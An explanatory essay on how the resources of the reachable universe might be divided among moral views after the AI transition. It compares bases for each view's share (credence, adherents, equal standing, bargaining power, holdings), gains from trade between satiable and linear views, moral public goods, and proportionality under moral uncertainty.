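# How to divide the long-term future among value systems: the grounds for each view's share

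## What would it mean to give each value system a share of the future?

A value system, or view, is a reasonably coherent set of convictions about what is worth bringing about. Examples include Catholic ethics and total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing in them. People with different views have always affected one another through their choices, but the effects have mostly been limited to one planet and a limited time. That could change during the transition, the period in which artificial intelligence comes to exceed human abilities and opens the resources of space to large-scale use. Forethought, a research organisation that studies this period, argues in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the Solar System, and that how people allocate them could shape the future for a very long time.

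One response would be to work out the best use of those resources and apply it everywhere. The record of such attempts is poor. According to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, members of every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society looks like, and their descendants found the mistakes obvious. Another response is to divide the resources, so that the holders of each view direct some of them according to their own values. A view's *share* is the fraction its holders direct at the outset, before any trade. The *basis* is the fact about the view that determines the size of its share. Anyone who favors dividing the resources still has to name a basis and defend it.

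### What there is to divide

Space is expanding, and on the standard cosmological model the expansion is speeding up, so distant galaxies recede until nothing sent from Earth could ever reach them. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the region still within reach the affectable universe. It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years. He estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies (17.5 billion before rounding), less than 5% of those astronomers can currently observe, and between $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ stars. *A Map of the Universe* separately calculates that radio signals from Earth will ever pass only about $2 \times 10^{21}$ stars. It puts the limit of reach at a redshift of 1.69, where redshift measures how much expansion has stretched a galaxy's light on its way here. *The Expanding Universe* (2025) gives a similar limit of about 1.8.

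Our own galaxy is a tiny part of that total. On Ord's figures, the Milky Way radiates about $4 \times 10^{37}$ watts and all the reachable galaxies together radiate about $4 \times 10^{46}$, so our galaxy supplies roughly a billionth of the starlight. That is more than its share by count, one galaxy in 20 billion, because the Milky Way is much brighter than the average galaxy. The Sun supplies one part in $10^{20}$ of the starlight.

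In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe a design in which fixed launchers fire small self-copying probes at other galaxies, where the probes build whatever they need from local material. They calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to start the settlement of every reachable galaxy. The design relies on machines that do not yet exist, so it is evidence that physics permits the project but little evidence that people will attempt it.

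How much matter we could reach depends heavily on travel speed. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, Ord calculates that a top speed of 10% of the speed of light would leave only a thousandth of the matter within reach. A forum summary of the probe study, *what are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*, lists 116 million reachable galaxies for probes launched at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%. These counts are well below what Ord's rule would give, probably in part because a coasting probe loses speed as space expands, while Ord assumes craft that maintain their speed. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin intergalactic plasma, and nobody knows how to use either. Other civilisations may also have reached some of the matter first, and the limits would need recalculating if the expansion of space turns out not to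 accelerate.

These doubts about the total matter less than one might expect, because each view's share can be set as a fraction of whatever the total turns out to be. There is also no physical need to decide quickly. Ord finds that the affectable universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, so a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of it.

### The Milky Way and everything else

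In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe how the future could be divided between two groups. Most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and would be content with a common-sense utopia, roughly a world that achieves today's ideals of prosperity, freedom and happiness. A smaller group are total utilitarians. The first group turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the second settles all the other accessible galaxies as it sees fit. Each group gets a future very close to the best it could have had.

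The arrangement works because the two views place different value on additional resources. The common-sense view in the example is *satiable*, meaning that its holders get nearly all they want from a small amount of resources, and one galaxy with some 250 billion stars is plenty. Total utilitarianism is *linear*, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much. The utilitarians lose about a billionth of what they could have achieved if they go without the Milky Way, while the majority loses almost nothing by going without the other 20 billion galaxies.

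No such painless split exists if the majority also wants every galaxy, but for some other purpose. A toy model in *the value of moral diversity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with an auction of space resources. "Easygoers" bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, while the cheap distant galaxies go to two rare groups: the "bodhisattvas", whose projects the model counts as valuable, and their "rivals". If $B$ and $R$ are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals, the future achieves a fraction $B/(R+B)$ of its possible value. If each group contains one person in 10,000, that fraction is half, however contented the easygoers are.

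The Milky Way case shows that a good division is possible between some pairs of views, but it is not a forecast. The essay *Stratified Utopia* develops a more general version, in which everyday human values get the resources near Earth and more exotic values get the distant ones. It puts the likelihood of something like this at about 5%.

The case also describes what the two groups end up with, perhaps after trading, while a share is what each group starts with. A utilitarian minority might start with 1% of everything and trade its part of the Milky Way for distant galaxies that the majority has little use for.

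### Votes, lotteries and joint plans

Suppose three views have claims of 60%, 30% and 10%. If these are shares, the holders of the third view decide what happens in a tenth of the galaxies, and they don't need anyone else's approval.

If the percentages are votes, the holders of the first view can win every decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that under majority rule, the majority could ban goods or activities that a minority values highly but the majority doesn't especially value. The ban might benefit the majority very little and still deprive the minority of nearly everything it hoped for. Dividing the universe into shares would limit what the majority could take away by vote, but it wouldn't replace voting entirely, since some matters, such as whether one group may attack another, would presumably still need common rules.

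A lottery would give the third view a 10% chance of directing everything. For a linear view, this is worth as much in expectation as a guaranteed tenth. For a satiable view it is far worse, because a guaranteed tenth already provides nearly everything its holders want, while the lottery leaves them with nothing nine times in ten. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* applies the same reasoning to rival countries, arguing that a country should much prefer a guaranteed four fifths of an enormous total to an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. That is right for a government whose wants are satiable, but a government with linear aims would be indifferent between the two.

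The percentages could also serve as weights in one joint plan for all the resources. A planner would score each possible plan $p$ by each view's standards, from 0 to 1, and choose the plan with the highest weighted total:

$$0.6\,v_1(p) + 0.3\,v_2(p) + 0.1\,v_3(p)$$

A single plan is attractive because it can serve several views at once. For example, hedonists, who care only about bliss, and people who care mainly about wisdom might both prefer one society of blissful and wise beings to two half-sized societies with one quality each. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who give this example, call this kind of outcome a hybrid good.

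But a weight doesn't guarantee a view any resources. Suppose all three views are linear and place no value on one another's projects. Each galaxy then adds 0.6 units of weighted value if it goes to the first view, 0.3 if it goes to the second and 0.1 if it goes to the third, so the best-scoring plan gives every galaxy to the first. The third view gets nothing despite its 10% weight, whereas a 10% share would guarantee its holders a tenth of the galaxies. They could still pool that share with others whenever a hybrid good would suit them better.

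### Who holds the share

A view cannot sign a contract or launch a probe. Somebody has to act for it, and there are two ways to arrange this.

The share can belong to the view itself, as an endowment belongs to a charitable purpose. Trustees would then spend the share on what the view recommends, whoever its followers are. Someone would have to decide what the view requires, and what happens if everyone who holds the view, wholly or in part, changes their mind.

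The resources could instead belong to individuals, who spend them as they see fit. This avoids the need to interpret doctrines, and it lets people divide their spending among several convictions or revise those convictions. The drawback is that people also spend on themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that today's billionaires own around \$16 trillion, which would yield \$800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about \$50 billion a year, or 6% of that yield. If people become much richer, they may spend more on aims that are hard to satiate, but those aims need not be moral ones, since a person might want more galaxies simply to own them.

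Even people who share a moral aim may fail to fund it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with something that everyone values. Suppose, for illustration, that each person values a galaxy devoted to the common good a thousandth as much as a galaxy filled with their own copies. Acting alone, every owner prefers the copies. If all million switched together, each would get a thousand times as much value as the copies provide. Shares held by views would avoid this particular problem, because their trustees would not have the option of making copies of themselves. If individuals held the shares, they would need some way to bind themselves jointly.

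Who holds a share is a separate question from what determines its size. One could set each view's share of the galaxies by its number of adherents, then either put that share in trust for the view or give it directly to the adherents.

### Five bases

The first basis is *credence*, the degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that a moral theory is correct. A view with a credence of 0.2 would direct a fifth of the resources, or about 4 billion galaxies by Ord's count.

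The second ground for a view's share is the number of people who hold it. A view held by a quarter of humanity would get a quarter of the future. With about 8 billion people alive, each person would account for about two and a half galaxies.

Third, every view could receive an equal share, on the ground that all views have *equal standing*. With fifty views on the list, each would get 2%.

Under the fourth basis, bargaining power, each view gets what its holders could secure in a negotiation. That depends on how much power the parties have and on the disagreement point, which is what each party would get if they failed to agree.

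The fifth basis is *holdings*, the property people own before the transition. The web essay *if stars were given out today* divides an assumed $2 \times 10^{21}$ stars by today's worldwide assets of about \$450 trillion, which gives roughly 4.4 million stars per dollar. Another essay, *on owning galaxies*, calls it naive to assume that today's property rights would survive the arrival of such powerful AI.

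People use "equal standing" for two different ideals. One is the equality of persons, which holds that nobody's convictions should count for more than anybody else's. This leads to shares proportional to each view's number of adherents. The other ideal, the equality of views, leads to equal shares because it holds that no value system should rank above another, however many people hold it.

Equality of persons and equality of views can lead to very different shares. If a billion people hold one view and a million hold another, equality of persons gives the larger view a thousand times as much. Equality of views gives both the same amount, so each member of the smaller group has a thousand times as much say as each member of the larger one.

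Two well-known liberal ideas support the equality of views less than they seem to, and are at least as compatible with counting persons. Forethought mentions both in notes to its essay on the society to aim for after superintelligence. The first is liberal neutrality, the ideal that the state should have no view on the moral good. A state can decline to judge between a sect of a hundred and a religion of a billion without giving them equal territory. The second is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own visions, members may leave as they wish, and nobody may impose a vision on others. People choose their communities individually, so a vision that nobody wants to live under would attract no members.

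### Four tests

Every basis for dividing the future faces the same four tests. The first is whether it justifies a view's claim to a share. Many facts about a view, such as the age of its oldest text, could be used to set definite shares without giving anyone a reason to accept them. A basis has to connect the fact it relies on to an entitlement to direct resources, or to some good that the division would do.

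The second test is whether anyone can measure the basis for a share. Records of wealth exist but are patchy. Censuses cover religion but seldom population ethics, and no instrument can measure the probability that a moral theory is true.

Third, once people know the basis for dividing shares, they will act in the ways it rewards, and some of what they do may be harmful. Threats are the most serious case. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe someone who is indifferent to animals and threatens to mistreat many of them to extract resources from someone who cares about them. A basis that rewards such threats encourages more of them, and if anyone carries them out, the result could be worse than not dividing the future at all.

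The last test is whether the parties would accept the division and keep to it. Those strong enough to refuse must prefer their share to what they could get without an agreement, and they must keep honouring the division after the balance of power shifts. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad, which would make it much easier to hold the parties to the division. But the parties would still have to agree to it first, probably before such contracts were available.

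## How much does the initial share matter if views can trade?

Whether their view directed 1% or 50% of the reachable universe would matter very little to some people and enormously to others. How much it matters depends on how quickly additional resources lose their value on the view in question, and on whether the holders of other views want the same resources.

The holders of a satiable view might achieve 99% of what they want with one well-chosen galaxy. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a share of one millionth already gives them 20,000. Raising that share to a half would add at most the remaining 1%. For a linear view, the same increase makes the future 500,000 times as good.

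Even a satiable view can do badly if its holders need a particular place. Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (October 2025) gives the example of religious people who care about Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges and wouldn't accept an equivalent site elsewhere. They would have little use for twenty thousand random galaxies and would probably want to trade most of them for rights over one small part of Earth.

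### Views that want different resources

In *Moral Trade*, Ord uses the term for exchanges that leave both parties feeling that the world is a better place or that they have better met their moral obligations. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about littering, so Bob starts recycling on condition that Annie stops littering. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people with different values will find plenty to trade in space too. One group might want planets in the habitable zone while another wants to preserve beautiful regions. Only some people will be impatient, and some will be more willing than others to accept a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

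*Stratified Utopia* has a worked example. It divides human values into "mundane" ones, such as raising children and being admired by one's friends, and "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values mostly concern resources near Earth, and exotic values mostly concern the distant ones. Let $x$ be the fraction of near resources that goes to the exotic view and $y$ the fraction of distant resources that does. The value of the outcome to each view is

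$$U_m = 100(1-x) + (1-y), \qquad U_e = x + 100y$$

An equal split of both kinds of resource ($x = y = 0.5$) gives each view $50 + 0.5 = 50.5$. If the mundane view's holders trade their half of the distant resources for the other half of the near ones, $x$ falls to 0, $y$ rises to 1, and each view gets 100. Both sides nearly double their totals because each gives up resources that the other values 100 times as much.

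Nardo starts from an equal split, but the same formulas apply to unequal shares. The results below assume that the two sides settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains, a standard rule called Nash bargaining.

| Exotic view's share | Exotic view: before trade | Exotic view: after trade | Mundane view: before trade | Mundane view: after trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 51.0 | 100.0 | 100.5 |
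| 10% | 10.1 | 100 | 90.9 | 100 |
| 50% | 50.5 | 100 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 99% | 100.0 | 100.5 | 1.0 | 51.0 |

Any share between about 2% and 98% leads to exactly the same outcome. Below 2% the share matters, but even 1% of everything is enough to trade for about half of the distant resources. If views differed this neatly, almost any basis for the shares would lead to the same outcome.

The deal leaves the exotic view with nearly all the stars, and Nardo admits that something troubles her about calling that fair. She answers that attempts to equate value with an easily measured quantity, such as gold or land, have a poor record, and she sees no reason to expect counting stars to do better.

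A more serious worry is that the two kinds of value may no longer concern different resources by the time anyone divides them. Nardo puts the chance that they still will at only 45%. She gets her 5% estimate for a stratified future by multiplying this by three other rough guesses: 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that both kinds of value have comparable influence, and 30% that the arrangement lasts. People with ordinary wants might tell an AI system to make them as much money as possible, and the system would go after distant galaxies on their behalf. People who compete for status might want those galaxies too, although Nardo suspects that status would depend more on the price of what someone owns than on the number of stars, and resources near Earth would cost more.

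The formulas also assume that neither side minds what the other does with its part. A commenter on the essay objected that some people see wild nature as full of horrific suffering, while others would find life in a fully AI-managed environment torture, and no division will satisfy both. Nardo replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about it at every scale, so they would care far more about the distant resources than about Earth. That seems right, but they would also care about suffering in other people's galaxies, so the size of everyone else's share would matter to them as well as their own. Nardo also concedes that contested holy sites don't fit the scheme, such as the Temple Mount, where some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

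### Views that want the same resources

Now suppose that two linear views both regard all galaxies as interchangeable, and that each places no value on what the other would build. If the first view has a share $s$, then

$$U_1 = 100s, \qquad U_2 = 100(1-s)$$

In this case, any galaxy that changes hands helps one view exactly as much as it hurts the other, so no trade could benefit both. A view that starts with 10% of the resources ends with 10% of what it could have had, and the basis chosen for the initial division therefore determines how well each view does.

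Hybrid goods, which serve two views at once, are the possible exception. Suppose a galaxy devoted to a hybrid achieves a fraction $h$ of the best possible result by each view's standards. If $h$ is 0.8 and the two views start with equal shares, they can devote every galaxy to the hybrid and each get 80% of the best possible result instead of 50%. If $h$ is a half or less, they do at least as well by splitting the galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many hybrids score above a half on both views, since the most efficient way to produce value on a linear view is likely to be very specific. They conclude that mutual gains from trade are especially unlikely when the prevailing views are linear and give the far future as much weight as the present.

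Similar views aren't necessarily better trading partners, either. In another of their examples, Annie and Bob both think worship is what matters but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie and Bob have little to offer each other, because nobody can worship both gods in a single act. Either would probably do better trading with Claudia.

The initial division among linear views is unusually important, and satiable views may not hold much of the universe for long. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) predicts that people who value extra resources less as they gain more will trade away most of their resources to people with linear preferences, who value each extra unit equally. Among the linear views, moral convictions would then compete with private projects, such as filling galaxies with copies of oneself.

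MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if 1 in $N$ people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists will make up something like 10 in $N$ of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would be about 1% of the linear group.

The guess of a factor of ten is a judgment about two opposing tendencies and isn't based on data. Few people today have values on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists, which supports the guess. But reflection with superintelligent advisers might make linear views much more common. Great wealth might too, and the wants it produces could be selfish.

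The guess can be right only if at most a tenth of the population has linear preferences. In a population of 1,000 with one altruist, altruists can be 1% of the linear group only if that group has at most 100 members. If wealth gave half the population linear preferences, the altruist would be one of 500 and the factor would be at most two. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own argument about wealth thus gives some reason to think that ten is too high. The guess also counts people, who may own very different amounts, and it includes altruists of every kind, although they disagree about what is good.

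### Goods that everyone values a little

One kind of trade works well between linear views. It requires people to share some aim, even if they care about it much less than about their own projects.

In Forethought's example of a million galaxy owners, each owner loses by switching alone to the common good, but all of them gain a thousandfold by switching together. Each owner values a private galaxy 1,000 times as much as one devoted to the common good, so the deal works only with more than 1,000 participants. With 500 owners, each would give up a private galaxy worth 1 and get $500 \times 0.001 = 0.5$, so nobody would want the deal.

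*Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020) makes the same point with rich nobles who care very little about the poor. A noble who gives alone sacrifices more than the gift seems worth, but may favor a heavy tax on all nobles because the others would then pay too. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it.

Forethought models this with \$100 trillion and, in two of the three cases, 10 billion people to share it. In the model, people can spend on simulations of themselves, on a good that everyone values, or on basic needs, where extra spending soon adds little value. Each person values a dollar spent on self-simulation 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on that shared good.

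| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Self-simulations | Common good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | \$400 | nearly \$100 trillion | \$0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | \$4 trillion | \$96 trillion | \$0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | \$1 trillion | \$0 | \$99 trillion |

The preferences are the same in all three rows. Forethought tentatively infers from this that power should be spread widely, provided that people can act together. It considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million between private and common goods quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. If the ratio were a million, 10,000 owners of the universe would fund no common good of this sort, however well they cooperated.

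Getting people to cooperate is hard, though, because everyone would prefer that others pay. An assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough people sign, is one possible remedy. Forethought considers 1,000 people who value the common good at 1% of their private one and who each pay \$1 if at least 90% of them sign. A successful contract would give each signatory about \$9 of value for that dollar, but it succeeds only about a third of the time, since people are tempted to hold out in the hope that enough others will sign. Requiring everyone to sign removes the temptation, but then a single refusal ends the deal. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the common good, so that nobody asks them to pay for it. Forethought concludes that governments with the power to tax are the best approach for now, and it recommends avoiding arrangements with millions of independent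 owners or states and no common authority.

The case for spreading power also depends on how people weigh private consumption against common causes. If people value each extra unit of private consumption less and can't cooperate, spreading resources can reduce spending on the common good, because satisfying one ruler's private wants takes fewer resources than satisfying a whole population's. But if people give a fixed fraction of their wealth to common causes whatever those causes cost, as they roughly do today, neither cooperation nor the distribution of power would change the total given.

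Forethought also discusses evidential cooperation in large worlds, which would make the distribution of power on Earth much less important. People who cooperate in this way treat their own choice as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere in the universe, or in other universes, will choose. Even a dictator might then fund common goods, reasoning that countless others are deciding in the same way. But the dictator would have to accept a disputed theory of rational choice and believe that those other minds exist.

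A good that many people want can still be worthless or harmful. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers as something people might agree to fund, and by Forethought's standards even private consumption would be better. People also won't necessarily join the largest group available. A nationalist who values the good of the nation 100 times as much as a good that all of humanity shares would get more from a deal with a billion fellow nationalists than from one with 10 billion people worldwide.

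## Should a view's share match the probability that it is true?

People who can't decide between two moral theories often split their donations between the causes each one favours. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe Jane, who wants to give away her fortune but is torn between two theories. One implies that she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and the other that she should support soup kitchens in her home town. The three philosophers think she should fund both. Under their rule, which they call Proportionality, someone with x% credence in a moral theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. If humanity followed the same rule, each view's share of the galaxies would equal humanity's credence in it.

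Jane's choice is fairly easy because soup kitchens don't interfere with deworming. In a harder case, she gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and to anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. If she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, their effects cancel out. Malaria nets have some value under both theories, though neither ranks them first, so spending everything on nets would be better according to both. A simple split misses this option because it funds each theory's first choice separately, without allowing a compromise.

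### Theories as property owners

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* allows such deals. Lloyd imagines that each theory has an owner who is certain that the theory is true and wants only what it recommends. Each owner starts with a share of the decision-maker's resources proportional to her credence in that owner's theory. Owners can spend their shares in any way open to the decision-maker, trade with each other or sign contracts. The decision-maker should do everything that the owners, taken together, would end up doing. Splitting a theory into two similar versions gains nothing, because the versions also split its credence.

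Suppose someone has 100 units of money and 50% credence in each of two theories. She can buy three goods in amounts $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the theories value the result at

$$V_1 = 10x + 9y - 10z, \qquad V_2 = -10x + 9y + 10z$$

If each owner spends her 50 units on her favourite good, the benefits and harms cancel and both theories score 0. If the owners instead sign a contract to buy only the middle good, both theories score 900.

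Contracts can also cover later decisions. In another of Lloyd's examples, the person receives 100 units now and 100 later. One theory has more at stake in the first purchase, and the other in the second. Each theory scores 750 if the owners split both budgets, but 1,100 if each owner controls all of the budget that matters more to her.

Several deals may benefit everyone, so the owners need a rule for choosing one. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash bargaining, which requires each theory to score the options on a numerical scale. Some theories only rank them, and Lloyd prefers a rule that works with rankings alone. Each owner ranks the efficient deals that nobody would refuse, and the owners choose the deal whose worst ranking is best. If three owners rank three deals X-Y-Z, Z-Y-X and Y-X-Z, they choose Y, the only deal that nobody ranks last. (Credences could also serve as weights in the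 bargaining itself, a variant that belongs with bargaining power.)

Some choices can't be divided, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two other people. Lloyd would give each theory a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to our credence in it. Someone with 10% credence in a theory that favours pushing would have a 10% chance of pushing the man. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that one of them finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They offer the alternative of doing whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. With billions of galaxies to hand out, indivisible choices would mostly concern unique places such as Jerusalem and rules that have to bind everyone.

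Suppose one owner gives up resources today in return for a promise of resources next year, but the decision-maker then loses most of her confidence in that owner's theory. Lloyd thinks the owner's claim should shrink with her confidence, because otherwise she would be acting on convictions she no longer has. For each new decision, he reworks the whole sequence of past choices as if she had always had her present credences and evidence, and she does what the owners would then have agreed to.

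Among real groups of people, regularly adjusting shares to match current credences could discourage saving. Suppose two views have equal credence and start with 50 galaxies each. The trustees of one view use up all of theirs, while the trustees of the other save theirs. If society then divides the remaining 50 by credence, the first view ends up with 75 galaxies in total and the second with 25, although the credences haven't changed. Trustees would expect this and hurry to use their galaxies. A society that wanted to adjust shares would need to record what each view had already used and count it against later claims.

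### Why not give everything to the best bet?

The best-known rival rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the moral reasons for doing it if that theory is true. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average of these values across theories, weighted by credence in each theory. As Lloyd recounts, William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend the rule partly by analogy. Maximising expected value is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, so they think it should also be the standard way to handle moral uncertainty.

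Lloyd compares the two rules in the case of a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Each theory implies that a dollar does five times as much good if it goes to the favoured cause. If she gives $h$% of her money to health, the health theory values the result at $5h + (100 - h) = 100 + 4h$, and the other theory values it at $h + 5(100 - h) = 500 - 4h$. The expected choiceworthiness is

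$$0.6(100 + 4h) + 0.4(500 - 4h) = 260 + 0.8h$$

This rises with every dollar that goes to health, so under the rule she should give nothing to future generations. Under the Property Rights Theory, Lloyd's name for his own approach, she gives 60% to health and 40% to future generations. The two owners would gain nothing by trading.

| Division of the money | Value if the health theory is true | Value if the other theory is true | Expected value |
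|---|---|---|---|
| All to health | 500 | 100 | 340 |
| 60% health, 40% future generations | 340 | 260 | 308 |
| All to future generations | 100 | 500 | 260 |

The proportional split lowers the donor's expected value by about 9%, but it gives her 260 instead of 100 if the less likely theory is true.

The loss from proportional shares can be larger when linear views compete for galaxies and place no value on each other's projects. Suppose two such views have credences of 60% and 40%, with equal amounts at stake. If the more likely view gets everything, the expected result is 60% of the best possible future. Under a proportional split, there is a 60% chance that the true view gets 60% of the galaxies and a 40% chance that it gets 40%, so the expected result is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$. The sum of the squared credences can never exceed the largest credence, so proportional shares can't be justified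 as the way to maximise expected value, at least for views like these.

Their defenders mostly appeal to compromise instead. Kaczmarek and colleagues think a rule for moral uncertainty should look for the best compromise between theories rather than the best gamble. Lloyd adds that gambles on moral theories don't average out the way bets on dice do over many rolls. A theory that is wrong about one choice is wrong about every other choice of the same kind, so a planner who uses all 20 billion galaxies as one theory recommends is in effect staking them all on a single bet.

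The appeal to compromise is easier to accept when the theories have living followers, because somebody loses out if a view gets nothing. But then the followers seem to have the claim, and it is no longer obvious why the probability that they are right should determine the size of their share.

### When one theory has more at stake

A different objection is that proportional shares ignore how much each theory says is at stake. In the donor's case, suppose that everything matters twice as much if the theory about future generations is true. Expected choiceworthiness becomes

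$$0.6(100 + 4h) + 0.4 \times 2(500 - 4h) = 460 - 0.8h$$

and the donor should now give all her money to future generations. The switch happens as soon as the stakes on that theory are more than 1.5 times as high. Under the Property Rights Theory she would still split the money 60/40, even if the stakes were a hundred times as high. Many people would find that hard to accept, since it seems reasonable to pay more attention to a possibility when more depends on it.

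But a rule that responds to stakes can let a very improbable theory determine the whole decision. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a charity that claims to save souls from eternal damnation. A donor may think the religion behind it is almost certainly false, but accept that if it is true, saving a soul matters astronomically more than saving a life. A donor who maximises expected choiceworthiness may then have to give the charity everything. If each view's share is proportional to its probability, the donor spends only a tiny part of the budget according to the religion.

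Lloyd replies to the objection by denying that stakes can be compared across theories. His example involves total utilitarianism and average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average happiness. In it, the population could grow from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halves. If a unit of total happiness matters as much under total utilitarianism as a unit of average happiness does under average utilitarianism, then total utilitarianism has 12 billion times as much at stake. Lloyd finds this implausible. He argues that any other exchange rate would give the wrong result in some other case, such as one where adding a billion people would lower average happiness by 0.1%.

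The second example is weaker than he suggests. An exchange rate of 12 billion to one makes the stakes equal for the two theories in the first case. At the same rate, and again starting from 6 billion people, the stakes in the second case are about 83 times as high for total utilitarianism as for average utilitarianism. That seems roughly right, since a billion happy people would come into existence and average wellbeing would hardly fall.

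Defenders of comparison also point to two versions of utilitarianism that value human welfare identically, but only one of which also counts animals. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think it is obvious that saving a human life matters equally on both. Lloyd answers that the versions disagree about humans, because only one of them would allow harming a human to benefit animals. But that disagreement could come entirely from the value of the animals, so it doesn't show that the human life matters more on one version.

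Lloyd's scepticism is more convincing when the theories share no obvious unit. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, described this difficulty in 2018 when comparing grants that help people with grants that help chickens. Suppose a donor has 50% credence that a chicken's life matters 1% as much as a human's and 50% credence that it matters a billionth as much. If she assumes that a human life is worth the same on both views, one human is worth about 200 chickens. If she assumes instead that a chicken's life is worth the same on both, one human is worth about 500 million chickens. Her credences are the same in both calculations, and neither view determines which unit she should hold fixed.

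Trade partly meets the objection without any such comparison. A theory's owner can give up influence over matters she considers minor in exchange for influence over those she considers important. But the owners of two linear views can't make such a trade if they want the same galaxies, so each view's share would stay equal to its credence, however much one owner claimed was at stake.

### Whose credences?

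Jane has to consult only her own credences. Humanity has about eight billion sets of them, and they disagree. If $c_{ij}$ is person $j$'s credence in view $i$, a simple way to combine them is

$$s_i = \sum_j w_j\,c_{ij}$$

where $s_i$ is the view's share and $w_j$ is the weight that person $j$'s opinion gets. The weights add up to 1.

If everyone is weighted equally, each view's share is the public's average credence in it. Suppose 60 people out of 100 have 70% credence in view A and 30% in view B, and the other 40 are certain of B. View A gets $0.6 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of the resources and B gets 58%, although most people favour A. If everyone were certain of the view they favour, A would get 60%, the same as from counting adherents. If one person were certain of a view and everyone else gave it no credence, it would get about two and a half galaxies.

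A's supporters lose 18 percentage points here because they admit that they might be wrong. That gives them a reason to exaggerate their certainty, which is part of the wider problem of misreported convictions. Even honest answers would be poor evidence of which view is true. Averaging many guesses works well when people make mistakes independently, but people tend to learn morality from their families and neighbours, so a billion of them may share a mistake.

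If shares are meant to track the truth, it makes sense to give more weight to people who have studied the question. But nobody can check a moral specialist's record the way they can check a weather forecaster's. The choice of specialists would also largely determine the result. Suppose theologians on average have 80% credence in some religious ethic and moral philosophers have 10%. A panel with equal numbers of each would give it a 45% share, while a panel with nine philosophers for every theologian would give it 17%. The followers of a large religion would also be unlikely to accept a small share on the grounds that a few hundred academics doubted their faith.

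The weights could also be proportional to wealth. The formula then describes what would happen if everybody divided their own property according to their own credences, as Lloyd recommends. His theory is about how a person should use what she has and doesn't cover how much she should have, so applying it to a society requires another principle to set the weights.

One could also wait and use the credences that people reach after long reflection. An example from Lloyd suggests that believers in rival views might support this. Someone with 50% credence in each of two theories can pay an infallible oracle to tell her which is true. Without the oracle, the theories' owners would agree on a compromise worth 900 to each. With it, the winner gets 1,000 minus the fee. Each owner is certain that her own theory is true, so she expects to win and would agree to any fee below 100.

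Real reflection is fallible, though, and a believer who expected it to be biased against religion would have good reason to refuse. People may also disagree about what counts as reflection. A monk who prays and a philosopher who reads for thirty years have both reflected, and they might well disagree more than when they started.

If reflection did produce agreement, the shares could become very unequal. For example, if everyone ended up 99% confident in one view, that view would direct 99% of the galaxies. Proportional shares keep the future diverse only while people remain uncertain or divided. That is an advantage for someone who cares mainly about truth, but a serious drawback for someone who wants to divide the universe so that different people can live by different values.

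### If there are no moral facts

Perhaps no moral theory is true. Each theory would then have zero probability of being true, and the rule, read literally, would give no view a share.

Suppose a person has 50% credence that there are no moral facts, 30% in view A and 20% in view B. Proportionality doesn't require the obvious solution, which is to ignore the first 50% and divide everything 60/40 between A and B because a theory on which nothing matters gives no reason to want resources. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a man who can donate his savings to buy malaria nets or spend them on his dream car. He is confident in a common-sense theory that permits both. They conclude that he may either donate this theory's share of his money or put it towards the car. By the same reasoning, the half of the universe that corresponds to the person's credence in no moral facts could go to any purpose.

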